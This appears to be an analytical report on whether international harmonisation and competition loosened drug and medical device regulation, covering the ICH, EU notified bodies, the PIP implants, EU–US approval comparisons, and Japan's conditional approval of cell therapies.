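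American policy later shifted towards faster review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for review deadlines, and a 1997 law added prompt review to the agency's mission. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020) found that withdrawals of drugs for safety reasons in the US rose dramatically between 1993 and 2004. That fits the view that faster review reduces safety, although an increase in new drugs could explain some of the rise.

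### How the ICH works

By the 1980s, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan wanted broadly similar evidence but differed on the details, so companies repeated tests for each one. In April 1990, the regulators and drug-industry associations of the three regions founded the International Conference on Harmonisation, or ICH. In 2015 it became the International Council for Harmonisation, a non-profit association under Swiss law that regulators from other countries can join.

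Work on a guideline starts with a concept paper, which goes to the ICH's governing body, as a Japanese official explains in *Regulatory science*. If the members take up the topic, they set up a working group of experts. An anniversary publication by the ICH describes five steps after that:

1. The working group agrees on a technical draft.
2. All members, including the industry associations, seek consensus on the draft, and the regulators then adopt it for consultation.
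3. Each regulator consults in its own country or region, and the working group goes through the comments.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline. The industry associations have no vote at this step.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home.

In the ICH's early years, the international federation of drug makers funded and housed it, and industry had as many votes as the regulators, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*. The regulators gained the final say only in 2012.

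In its first 30 years, the ICH produced nearly 70 guidelines covering manufacturing quality, safety tests in animals and cells, trials in people, and subjects that cut across these. A 1996 guideline sets out the duties of everyone who runs a clinical trial. Another, from 2000, gives a common format for applications, so companies no longer have to rearrange the same studies for each agency.

Each national regulator (or, in the EU, the European Commission) still decides whether to approve a drug and how to weigh its benefits against its risks. The guidelines don't bind companies, so an applicant can justify a different approach, though few would risk a costly application on one without asking the regulator first.

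In June 2021, the ICH had 18 members and 33 observers. The members included the regulators of China, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and those of Britain and Mexico have joined since. Regulators who join promise to implement the guidelines, and the ICH commissions surveys to check whether they do. The 2024 survey found that the EU implements the guidelines adequately and without unjustified changes, according to the European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. The survey asked companies as well as regulators, who might be expected to rate themselves well, and the two groups' answers closely matched across the regulators surveyed.

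Membership may also bring drugs to patients sooner. *Harmonizing health* (2025) measured how long companies waited after a drug's first approval anywhere before applying in ten markets, including China, India, Brazil and Egypt. ICH membership was associated with shorter waits. Several authors work for the drug company Sanofi, and the data come from 14 multinational companies. Countries also tend to join while their markets are growing and they are reforming their regulators, so the waits might have shortened anyway.

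### A compromise on animal tests

The ICH could have based its common rules on those of its strictest member, its laxest or somewhere between, and its guideline on long-term toxicity tests shows how it chose. In these tests, researchers give animals a drug every day for months, then check their organs for damage. At the first ICH conference in 1991, the three regions agreed that six months was enough for rats and other rodents, but not on how long to test non-rodents, usually dogs or monkeys. European law accepted six months, but requirements elsewhere led companies to run 12-month studies as well, partly repeating work.

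The FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999) reports that each region then reviewed its own records, and the three together picked 16 cases in which to compare the findings at six and 12 months. In some, the longer study had found nothing new. In others, the regulators couldn't agree whether the two studies were similar enough to compare. But in a number of cases, damage that was absent at six months had appeared by 12. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would or could have detected this damage, but they did not agree on whether it mattered for patients.

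They settled on nine months, and all three regulators endorsed the guideline in September 1998. The European Medicines Agency's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999) gives the same text, including a sentence that keeps six-month studies acceptable in the EU. EUPATI (2015), a European training programme for patients, reproduces a later ICH table that still has nine months as the general rule, with a footnote on six months for the EU. The FDA added exceptions, saying that six months might be enough for drugs people take only occasionally, such as migraine drugs, and that twelve might be better for the first drug of a new class or for a drug meant for long-term use that had gone through only short human trials.

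Whether this lowered the standard depends on which earlier requirement it is compared with. A company that planned to sell only in Europe could carry on as before. A company that sold in all three regions usually no longer needed a 12-month study, so its longest test became shorter. The loss of protection may have been small, because the regulators chose nine months to catch the damage that six-month studies had missed. But they relied on a handful of cases, and concluded only that nine-month studies "could have" caught the damage.

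### Did harmonisation loosen safety testing?

The sociologists Abraham and Reed argue in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* that the ICH's work on toxicology in the 1990s lowered standards. In their account, companies and regulators justified weaker tests by appealing to innovation and scientific progress, and promised patients faster access to better drugs in return. Abraham and Reed found no good scientific basis for the claim that safety would stay the same, and thought it highly implausible that patients gained overall.

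Cancer tests are a better example for the critics than the nine-month compromise. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) points out that by the late 1970s regulators in North America, western Europe and Japan already had the same standard, which required companies to test most new drugs for 18 to 24 months in both rats and mice. The ICH therefore had no difference to remove. Industry and the European and Japanese regulators wanted to drop the mouse study, arguing that tumours in mice were a poor guide to the risk to people. The FDA refused to accept tests in a single species, because a substance that causes cancer in two species is more likely to cause it in humans.

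A 1997 compromise let companies replace the long mouse study with a six-month test in mice genetically altered to develop tumours quickly. No one had yet shown that this test could reliably identify substances that cause cancer. Thirty companies then paid for most of a $35 million programme to find out, and industry scientists filled all nine seats on its steering committee. The programme tested 21 substances, of which six cause cancer in humans and 15 do not.

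From that choice, a company can learn a good deal about whether the test will wrongly flag a safe drug, which harms patients as well as the company, but less about whether it will miss a dangerous one. A test that misses one carcinogen in five would still have about a 26% chance of catching all six (0.8⁶), so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence that the test rarely misses carcinogens. Abraham and Ballinger, who carried out 53 interviews, see the episode as partial regulatory capture, in which an agency drifts towards the interests of the companies it oversees, but they add that regulators took firmer control later, when the problems with the new tests became too obvious to ignore.

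Regulators and companies describe the same events as scientists learning together how to test better. They have a stronger case with a test that companies once had to run, giving animals a single large dose to find the amount that killed them. NC3Rs' *Single dose acute toxicity studies*, from Britain's national centre for reducing the use of animals in research, describes how the centre, AstraZeneca and 17 other companies pooled their data on these tests. In 2009 the ICH stopped requiring them before the first trials in people. Dropping a test lowers safety only if the test would have changed someone's decision, and here the companies had looked at the evidence before the rule changed, whereas the evidence on the altered mice came afterwards.

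The regulators adopted the nine-month rule and the new mouse test by agreement. This was not a race to the bottom, because no country was trying to win business from the others with laxer rules. Critics complain that an organisation in which industry had half the votes tended to settle on less testing. But countries with weaker systems generally had to raise their standards to join, so harmonisation could tighten rules in China or Brazil while loosening them in the United States.

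### Competition for fees in Europe

Governments can write the same rules and still compete in how they apply them. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), John Abraham and Graham Lewis concluded that the EU's national drug agencies were competing to approve drugs quickly, and feared that safety would suffer. Under a system that began in 1995, a company could choose one national agency to assess many kinds of drug, and the other countries were supposed to accept the result. The agencies depended heavily on fees from the companies whose drugs they assessed, so an agency that took longer or asked more questions than its neighbours risked losing applications and the fees that paid its staff.

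This comes closer to the game in which each government gains by undercutting the others. The incentive is clear, but its effect on safety is harder to establish. An agency can work faster by using fees to hire more assessors or by reviewing applications less carefully, and approval times alone don't show which it did. Other member states could also object if they saw a serious risk to public health, so a careless agency could not count on them to accept its decisions. The EU has since moved most new drugs to the central procedure, where a committee of the European Medicines Agency appoints the lead assessors, so companies can't choose which agency leads the assessment. The FDA also charges fees, but companies have no other agency in the United States to apply to.

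### How often the EU and the United States agree

If shared rules had left one regulator much laxer than the other, the two should often disagree about the same drug. Mwango Kashoki and colleagues, officials at the two agencies, examined 107 applications for new medicines that both agencies had decided on between 2014 and 2016. According to Paquet's summary, the agencies' first decisions matched in 91% of cases, rising to 98% after they reconsidered applications that companies had resubmitted or asked them to re-examine.

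Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA at first turned down eight drugs that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved, and that the reverse happened once. Timing explains many of these splits. Companies often applied to the FDA first, with less evidence, and most of its later approvals came after they sent it data that the EMA had already seen. Two disagreements lasted, over a fertility drug and over ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, both of which the EU had approved and the United States had not. The EMA's *EMA/FDA analysis shows high degree of alignment in marketing application decisions* found that the agencies differed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked, and next most often because they received different data.

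The agreement rate is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it seems. Companies rarely submit drugs that they expect to fail, so both agencies approve most applications. If each approved 95% of applications at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. The study also found that the two agencies raised remarkably similar scientific questions about the same applications, which is better evidence.

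The study also doesn't cover drugs that only one agency considered. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and 424 that the EU approved. Both approved 347 of them within the period, while 185 were approved only in the United States and 42 only in the EU. These figures don't show that the FDA was laxer, because some companies may not have applied in Europe.

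For cancer drugs, the agencies more often differ over how much evidence is enough. In Kashoki's sample, the FDA gave 12 of 25 cancer drugs accelerated approval, its form of conditional approval, while the European agency used its equivalents for seven. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through its faster routes. In 19 of the 28 cases where the EU later approved the drug, it relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA on at least one part of the analysis.

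Sometimes the difference decides whether patients get the drug. In 2017 the FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. It relied on a trial in which patients on the drug had fewer hospital visits for these attacks, on average, than patients on a placebo. Two years later, the European agency's committee found that the main study had not shown that the drug reduced the attacks or the hospital visits, and advised against approval. The European agency was at first more lenient than the FDA with ataluren. It recommended conditional approval, but Pink Sheet's *Lebrikizumab Among Nine Drugs To Get EMA Nod* reports that the agency later advised against renewing that approval.

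## What happened when Europe admitted medical devices more easily than the United States?

American and European regulators came to require much the same evidence for drugs, but not for medical devices. Until the EU changed its law in 2017, companies could often sell a new heart valve in Europe years before they could in the United States. Many companies sold the same devices to similar patients in both places, so researchers could compare what happened under the easier and harder rules.

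### Two tests for high-risk devices

In the United States, the maker of a new high-risk device normally had to show that it was safe and effective, whereas in the EU the maker had to show that it was safe and performed as intended. An occluder, for example, is a small plug that doctors place in the heart to close a hole between its upper chambers, in the hope of preventing strokes. It performs as intended if it stays in place and closes the hole, but it is effective only if patients then have fewer strokes. Finding that out can take a trial with hundreds of patients over several years. According to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012), the FDA complained that notified bodies tended to settle for laboratory tests, literature reviews or small trials.

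The American system also had gaps. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, point out that only about 1% of new devices went through the FDA's strictest review. Most others were exempt or took the easier equivalence route, through which the FDA also cleared 228 applications for high-risk devices between 2003 and 2007. Even the strictest review often accepted weak trials. Of 123 studies supporting approvals of heart and blood-vessel devices, only 27% randomly assigned patients to treatments.

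Both systems admitted one notorious hip implant, the ASR, whose metal surfaces rubbed against each other. DePuy introduced it in 2003. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* recounts that both versions reached European patients through a claim of equivalence to existing implants. The FDA never approved one version but cleared the other through its own equivalence route. DePuy recalled both in 2010.

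### Competition inside a single law

Europe's device rules were already harmonised, but more than 70 notified bodies applied them, and manufacturers could choose which one to pay. They could not apply to two at once for the same device, but they could ask several for quotes first. A notified body known for asking awkward questions risked losing customers to one that asked fewer.

Europe's national drug agencies faced a similar temptation when they competed for fees. It was probably stronger for notified bodies, because many were private businesses and a device could go on sale without any other country accepting their assessment.

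The system could fail even if most notified bodies were careful. Suppose 68 out of 70 would refuse a dangerous implant. The manufacturer would need approval from only one of the other two to sell it across the EU. National authorities supervised the notified bodies and could withdraw their designation, and a manufacturer worried about lawsuits might prefer a thorough check, but neither of these would stop a company that wanted a lenient check.

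### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose silicone breast implants went to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It chose the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The French regulator, ANSM, reports in its *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020) that French inspectors visited PIP in June 2001, found many faults, accepted the company's answers and did not return for almost nine years. TÜV made regular checks but did not send its annual reports to the French agency.

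Doctors and other health professionals reported six ruptured implants in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. One surgeon wrote to the agency repeatedly and got no reply. When inspectors returned in March 2010, they found that PIP had been filling most of its implants with a gel that did not meet the requirements. The agency halted sales that month. Tests later showed that the gel irritated tissue and varied from batch to batch. Experts found no evidence that it raised the risk of cancer, but in December 2011 French ministers asked surgeons to offer removal to all the women.

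The PIP case is better evidence of weak supervision than of notified bodies undercutting each other, since PIP's fraud might have fooled a strict notified body too. ANSM doubted that even a surprise inspection would have exposed such an elaborate deception. But it also concluded that the European certification system was inadequate, especially in how authorities controlled notified bodies, and it recommended regular unannounced inspections that compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it sells. The case doesn't show that Europe's written standard was too low, because a company can pass a demanding clinical trial and then switch to a cheaper material.

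### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, tested the competition between notified bodies more directly. They made up a metal hip implant, modelled on one that its maker had recalled worldwide. They wrote in its file that tests had shown it released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. Posing as the manufacturer, they approached 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotes.

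The notified bodies competed on price, speed and how often their clients succeeded, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Their quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study, and one in Hungary said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the fake hip provisional approval.

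ITC said it had complied with the law. SGS, another of the companies involved, said its technical review would have caught the problem and it would have refused the certificate, as Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports. SGS may be right, since no notified body issued a final certificate and salespeople may promise more than engineers will approve. But the reporters found notified bodies using leniency to win business, and two of them had accepted a design even though its file described the danger.

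### Did patients do worse in Europe?

Scandals can't show whether the easier system was worse overall, because they leave out the patients who gained from earlier access. Kramer and colleagues looked for every study of how either system had performed up to July 2011, and found 20. In these studies, Europe approved the riskiest devices faster. In one sample of 46, European approval came about three years earlier on average. For devices that only had to be equivalent to an existing one, the gap was about four months, and by 2010 it had shrunk to 18 days.

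The studies couldn't establish which system was better for patients, largely because notified bodies kept the evidence behind their decisions secret. When one team asked manufacturers about 192 devices that had prompted British safety alerts or recalls, only four supplied the information. Researchers still had the same problem more than a decade later. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) found 139 studies of how devices are approved, adopted and monitored, nine of which examined approval in the EU.

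Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, got round the secrecy by using reports that they and their colleagues had written for the Austrian government, which had to decide whether hospitals should be paid for new treatments. The reports covered ten heart and blood-vessel treatments, involving 27 devices with European certificates. Seven also had American approval, which came three to seven years later. The European evidence was mostly small trials or reports on patients with no comparison group, whereas the FDA usually had larger randomised trials. For four of the 27 devices, the American application or trial had stopped, or the FDA had refused approval, because of doubts about safety or effectiveness. The Austrian reports came one to three years after the European certificates, so the notified bodies had probably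 seen even less evidence when they issued them.

One of the four was Symplicity, a catheter that destroys nerves around the arteries of the kidneys to lower blood pressure. It received its European certificate in 2008, after a small safety study, and European hospitals could buy it from then on. In 2014 a trial of 535 patients, meant to support American approval, found that it did not meet its main target for effectiveness.

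Other patients benefited from Europe's speed. Around 2007, two companies began selling aortic valves in Europe that doctors could insert through a catheter, without open-heart surgery. The PARTNER trial later tested one of them in 358 patients who were too ill for surgery. After a year, 31% of those who received the valve had died, compared with 51% of those who had standard treatment. Americans couldn't get that valve outside trials until late 2011. With it, about 20 more of every 100 patients too ill for surgery would have survived a year.

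In 2007 nobody could have known that the valve would save lives and that Symplicity would fail its trial. We know now because companies ran large trials to satisfy the FDA. European doctors seem to have waited for the results. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, Harvard researcher Thomas Hwang described work by Matthew Grennan and others, who found that sales in Europe stayed low until trial results came out. If so, early approval helped and harmed fewer Europeans than the dates suggest, and Europe's easier rule worked as well as it did partly because the United States had a stricter one.

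### What recalls can and can't show

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct comparison of safety. It followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European certificates between 2005 and 2010, tracking them to January 2016. Of the 232 that Europe approved first, 27% had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 that the United States approved first. After adjusting for factors such as device type and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2.

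The 232 include 103 devices that the United States had not approved. Some of these may have failed to meet the American standard, and the makers of others may never have applied. JBJS (2016), an orthopaedics journal's blog, notes that the United States approved orthopaedic devices in this sample faster than Europe did.

Five years earlier, a study paid for by AdvaMed, the American device makers' association, had reached a more reassuring conclusion. The Boston Consulting Group's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011) compared serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found similar numbers in the EU and the United States. The EU had no central list of recalls, so the consultants counted notices from five countries and multiplied by 1.66 to estimate the EU total. Kramer and colleagues point out that nobody can check whether that multiplier was right, and that the two systems may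 have recalled devices for different reasons.

Recalls are a poor measure of how well a regulator screens devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that entered the American market between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled 27% of those that had passed the FDA's strictest review and 11% of those that had only shown equivalence to an existing device. This gap doesn't show that stricter review makes devices less safe, because the FDA reserves its strictest review for the devices most likely to hurt people and watches them more closely afterwards.

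The number of recalls therefore depends on how dangerous the devices are, how many people use them and how hard anyone looks for faults. Hwang and colleagues could adjust for only some of this. If companies took their simpler devices to the FDA first, for example, those devices would have had fewer recalls under any rules. On the other hand, Europe's poor reporting probably hid some faults in devices sold only there, which would make the real gap larger than the one they found. Their result is decent evidence that devices approved first in Europe had more safety problems. It doesn't show whether European patients were worse off, because recalls don't measure how many people a device helped. Recalls also miss many devices that are harmless but useless, since there may never be a reason to withdraw them.

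### Pressure on the American regulator

American manufacturers used Europe's faster approvals to argue for easier rules at home. They said the FDA's delays forced them to export jobs and seek approval abroad first. In one survey of 204 device makers, 75% rated their experience with the European system as excellent or very good, and 16% said the same of the FDA. Industry and venture-capital groups paid for the survey, and companies may well prefer a regulator that requires less of them. *French Breast Implant Scandal May Alter US Medical Device Regulation Debate* (Gaffney, 2012) describes several years of lobbying by AdvaMed and others to bring American rules closer to Europe's.

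Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that Europe was using its patients as "guinea pigs", and European officials complained to the head of the FDA. In April 2012, Congress was considering a bill to renew the fees that companies pay for device reviews. That month the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, obtained an internal FDA report listing 12 types of device that Europe had approved and that the agency considered dangerous or ineffective. Star Tribune's *Dubious devices?* (2012) names them, including a sealant for lung incisions, a robotic drill for thigh bones, more than 160 skin fillers, at least 12 brands of heart occluder and the Zephyr valve for emphysema, a lung disease. Gaffney's *Internal FDA Report Slams European Regulation of Medical Devices as Ineffective* (2012) quotes Shuren's deputy, William Maisel, as saying that the agency had expected questions about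 the data it asks for, and that "this is the evidence".

The FDA picked these examples to defend itself, and a list of Europe's mistakes can't show how often Europe made them. Some of the devices also turned out to be useful. The FDA approved an occluder in 2016 and the Zephyr valve in 2018, after further trials showed that they helped carefully selected patients. Those trials gave doctors a much better idea of whom to treat, but some Americans who would have benefited waited years for the devices.

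PIP probably influenced the debate more than the list did. Gaffney observed in January 2012 that the scandal had undercut the manufacturers' best argument, because American women had been spared. Congress renewed the fees in July 2012 and kept the requirement to show effectiveness. Companies had been launching devices elsewhere and telling Congress about the lost jobs, which is the kind of pressure that could start a race to the bottom, but the United States did not adopt Europe's test.

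### Europe tightens its law

Europe moved towards the American position instead. The Commission had begun revising the device rules in 2008, before French inspectors uncovered the fraud at PIP, but the breast implants and the metal hips gave the work much more political support. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 required more clinical evidence for implants and other high-risk devices, and made it harder to rely on equivalence to a competitor's product. Manufacturers still chose and paid their notified bodies, but every notified body had to reapply for designation under stricter rules and make unannounced visits to factories. Devices already on sale needed new certificates too.

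The EU's new law created far more checking work and left far fewer notified bodies to do it. When the law took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under it, and Europe had over 500,000 devices on the market. It was also not always clear what the notified bodies would accept. Damkjær and colleagues quote a consultant who, when asked how much clinical evidence was sufficient under the new law, replied that "no one knows". In 2023, to avoid shortages, the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get new certificates.

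Some manufacturers dropped products that sold too little to justify the cost, including a few for children with heart defects. Others began to launch in the United States first. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, about half of the companies that answered said they were making or would make the EU a lower priority for the first approval of new devices. The association wanted lighter rules, so its members had a reason to exaggerate. Still, American companies had made the opposite complaint ten years earlier. Strict standards, delay and uncertainty can each drive companies away, and Europe now had all three. Tougher evidence may be worth the extra cost, but patients gain nothing when a device waits a year in a queue.

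The Commission proposed a revision on 16 December 2025. Trevino lists the main changes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The revision would put some devices in lower risk classes, end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, create a faster route for breakthrough devices and make the timing of notified bodies' decisions more predictable. Predictable timing could shorten the queue without lowering the standard. Lower risk classes and fewer renewals would mean less checking, and whether that is sensible depends on how many faults the checks were finding.

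The EU's push for reform is not clearly a race to the bottom. The EU has good reasons of its own to fix a system that delayed useful devices, and the United States had not loosened its rules to attract European companies. But losing first launches to the United States has made it easier to win support for reform.

The revision is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a single text. Parliament's health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, and industry and the testing companies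 objected to it for opposite reasons. Pharma Deutschland, a German industry group, complains in *MDR-Reform* that the member states would keep a duty to renew certificates. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that there would be too few independent checks, which its members earn money from, and weaker safety requirements for AI in devices.

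## Where have lax medical rules undercut strict ones?

American device makers failed to persuade Congress to adopt Europe's easier test. Companies and scientists who made a similar argument about regenerative medicine, which uses living cells to repair or replace damaged tissue, had more success. Several governments became willing to let companies sell cell treatments before anyone had run a convincing trial. Regulators had some reason to write special rules for cells, which are harder to standardise than chemicals, but a trial can still show whether patients get better.

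### From South Korea to Japan

In 2011 and 2012, South Korea's drug regulator approved three stem cell products, the first in the world, and it added a fourth in 2014, all without any change in the law. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner (2019) report in Science that experts abroad thought the regulator had accepted weak evidence for the sake of speed. South Korea's public health insurer also had doubts and paid for at most one of the four.

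Japan was spending billions of dollars to lead the same field. In November 2012, the Forum for Innovative Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, told a cabinet committee that South Korea had approved five times as many cell products as Japan since 2010. According to a paper from the trade ministry's research institute, Japan was ahead in research but behind in bringing products to market because of "tremendous regulatory disparities".

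The Japanese parliament responded in 2013 by creating a new legal category for these products and a system of conditional approval. A company must show that its product is safe enough and likely to work. It can then sell the product for up to seven years, usually with public insurance paying, while it collects data on every patient. Before that period ends, it must apply again and show that the product does work. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner know of no earlier case in which a country lowered its standard for a product because of what it was made of. Earlier exceptions had other grounds, such as the severity or rarity of a disease.

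The government wanted to compete with South Korea, and it also wanted private investors to take over some of the cost of research. Free-market campaigners contributed too. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank, had published a plan to let companies sell drugs while phase 2 trials were still running. An anti-tax campaigner translated an early version into Japanese and took it to members of the government. The year after the reform, Bianco and Sipp (2014), in *Regulation*, warned that American think tanks were using stem cells to promote deregulation in general and influencing policy in other countries.

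A second Japanese law, passed at the same time, covers clinics that offer cell treatments as a medical service. It partly tightened the rules, because these clinics had been almost unregulated and patients of a South Korean company operating in Japan had died. The law required clinics to register, though critics say registration made unproven treatments look official.

### Using one country's rules to bargain with another

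Sleeboom-Faulkner (2025), in *Regulatory Brokerage and Regulatory Cascades*, calls the wider pattern regulatory brokerage. People treat a difference between two countries' rules as something they can trade on. A company in a strict country may offer money or equipment to a partner in a lax one, which can offer easier permission in return. Researchers can also point to the lax country when they ask their own government for looser rules. Sleeboom-Faulkner gives five cases, all involving Japan:

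1. In 2005, an Indian-born heart surgeon working in Japan and several Japanese partners set up a company in Chennai. It grew stem cells for Indian hospitals, so the hospitals had to seek permission for the treatments and the company did not.
2. In 2012, Kawasaki Heavy Industries wanted to test a cell-growing robot in a clinical trial but thought Japan's rules too slow. It made an agreement with a university in Bangkok, with help from a Japanese government agency.
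3. Japanese scientists lobbied for the 2013 reforms at home. One of them, Teruo Okano, was acting head of the cabinet's medical innovation office, president of the professional society for the field, a co-founder of the industry group and the founder of a company that made sheets of cells.
4. At a 2016 symposium near Tokyo, a British delegate proposed combining two systems. A company would first test a treatment on people in Britain, add a study of about six patients in Japan and get conditional approval there. Japanese insurance would then pay for the treatment while the company ran a randomised trial in Europe.
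5. Japanese officials and companies promoted their system abroad. They invited foreign regulators to conferences, signed an agreement with an American-based industry alliance and pressed for international standards that would make their products easier to accept.

The Chennai and Bangkok ventures were regulatory arbitrage because they used lax rules without changing them, whereas the lobbying in Tokyo changed the rules. The British proposal would have used the new Japanese law to pay for trials elsewhere, and international standards based on Japan's model would have harmonised rules at a lower level of evidence. Sleeboom-Faulkner thinks that brokerage moved from individual scientists to governments, but accepts that the cases aren't directly connected and that one need not lead to the next.

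Partners in countries with laxer rules don't always want leniency. Thai scientists told Sleeboom-Faulkner that they didn't want their regulator to show favouritism, because leniency would damage Thailand's scientific reputation.

### Did other countries follow Japan?

Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner argue that Japan's reform led other governments to loosen their rules one after another. The evidence for this varies a good deal between countries.

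| Country | What changed | Link to a competitor | What complicates the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2013 | Conditional approval | Lobbyists and a government institute cited South Korea's lead | Free-market ideas and a wish for private investment |
| India, 2015 | First conditional approval of a stem cell product | Regulator cited the Japanese model | National guidelines became stricter in 2017 |
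| United States, 2016 | Faster route for promising cell treatments | Supporters of an earlier bill said Japan and Europe had moved ahead | The bill itself failed, and products still had to show effectiveness |
| Taiwan, 2018 | Special rules for cell therapy | Officials said they had adapted Japan's design | An accident in 2015 had shown the need for skin grown from cells |
| South Korea, 2019 | Law to speed up approvals | Japan's reform prompted the proposal | A scandal led to stricter follow-up of patients |

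Japan's reform is the clearest case of competition, because people who pressed for it wrote that they were losing to South Korea. South Korea later responded with a law of its own. Taiwan clearly copied Japan, but it may have had reasons other than competition. In 2015 an explosion at a Taiwanese water park burned about 500 people, and Japanese cell therapy helped to make up for a shortage of skin for grafts. After seeing this, Taiwan's government might have wanted Japan's rules even if it didn't care about attracting companies, although it did hope for foreign investment too.

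The American case is weaker. California's stem cell agency praised the Japanese system, and a Washington think tank used it to argue for a bill that would have let cell treatments go on sale after phase 2 trials. Congress rejected the bill but created a new FDA designation for regenerative medicines, which mainly offers closer contact with the agency and faster review. In Britain, a government expert group said in 2014 that Japan's law put the country at a disadvantage. The consequences Sleeboom-Faulkner reports are joint research projects with Japan, which don't weaken anyone's rules.

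Some countries tightened their rules instead. In 2019 Australia brought more treatments made from patients' own cells under regulation and restricted advertising by clinics. Regulators were also creating faster approval routes for many kinds of drugs in these years, so some of the loosening would probably have happened without Japan's influence.

So there was a partial race to the bottom. Governments loosened standards in response to one another, though several also added safeguards, and we can't tell whether each would have preferred stricter rules if the others had kept theirs strict. The effect on patients is even less certain. Allen (2019), in *Relaxing of regulations for regenerative medicines has cascading effect internationally*, quotes Sleeboom-Faulkner as saying that one would assume standards are slipping and risks rising, but that this is "hard to prove".

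### What happened to the products Japan approved early

By the end of November 2026, three products had reached the point at which Japan's system required full evidence. One passed, one failed, and the company behind the third gave up.

The first was HeartSheet, a treatment for severe heart failure made by the company Terumo. Technicians grow cells from the patient's thigh muscle into thin sheets, and a surgeon opens the chest and places the sheets on the heart. Japan approved HeartSheet in September 2015 based on a small trial without a comparison group. Terumo had five years to collect better evidence, and the government gave it three more when the company could not find enough patients.

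*Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024), from Japan's drug regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, states that surgeons then took muscle from 60 patients but transplanted sheets into only 49, mostly because the other patients' cells didn't grow properly. Terumo compared the treated patients with similar patients who had not used HeartSheet, and the regulator concluded that the data did not show that HeartSheet worked. In July 2024 a government panel refused full approval, though it said the original decision had not been inappropriate.

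This doesn't prove that HeartSheet was useless. Terumo had planned the comparison assuming that the sheets would raise two-year survival from 75% to 95%, counting only deaths from heart disease. If the true figure were 85%, which would still be a large benefit, a study with 49 patients in each group would have detected the improvement only about a quarter of the time. After nearly nine years of sales, it was still unclear whether the treatment, which involved opening patients' chests, had helped them.

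Collategene, a gene therapy for ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received conditional approval in 2019. Studies done after it went on sale did not reproduce the earlier trial results. The company, AnGes, withdrew its application for full approval, and the conditional approval lapsed in June 2024.

Stemirac, which uses stem cells from the patient's own bone marrow to treat spinal cord injuries, has done better. Its conditional approval in 2018 was based on a trial of 13 patients at a single hospital, 12 of whom improved by at least one grade on a standard scale of disability (春夏冬, 2026, *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*). But many people recover some function in the months after a spinal injury anyway, and the trial had no comparison group to show how many would have done so without the cells. Public insurance paid about 15 million yen ($140,000 at the time) for each treatment.

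The later evidence was better. The maker, Nipro, compared 27 treated patients who had the most severe injuries with 54 others, and 63 who had less severe injuries with 125 others. But patients were not assigned to the groups at random, so the treated patients may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their recovery. A panel met in private on 15 October 2026 and backed full approval while the results of these comparisons were still unpublished. Pharma Japan reports that Nipro received the approval in November.

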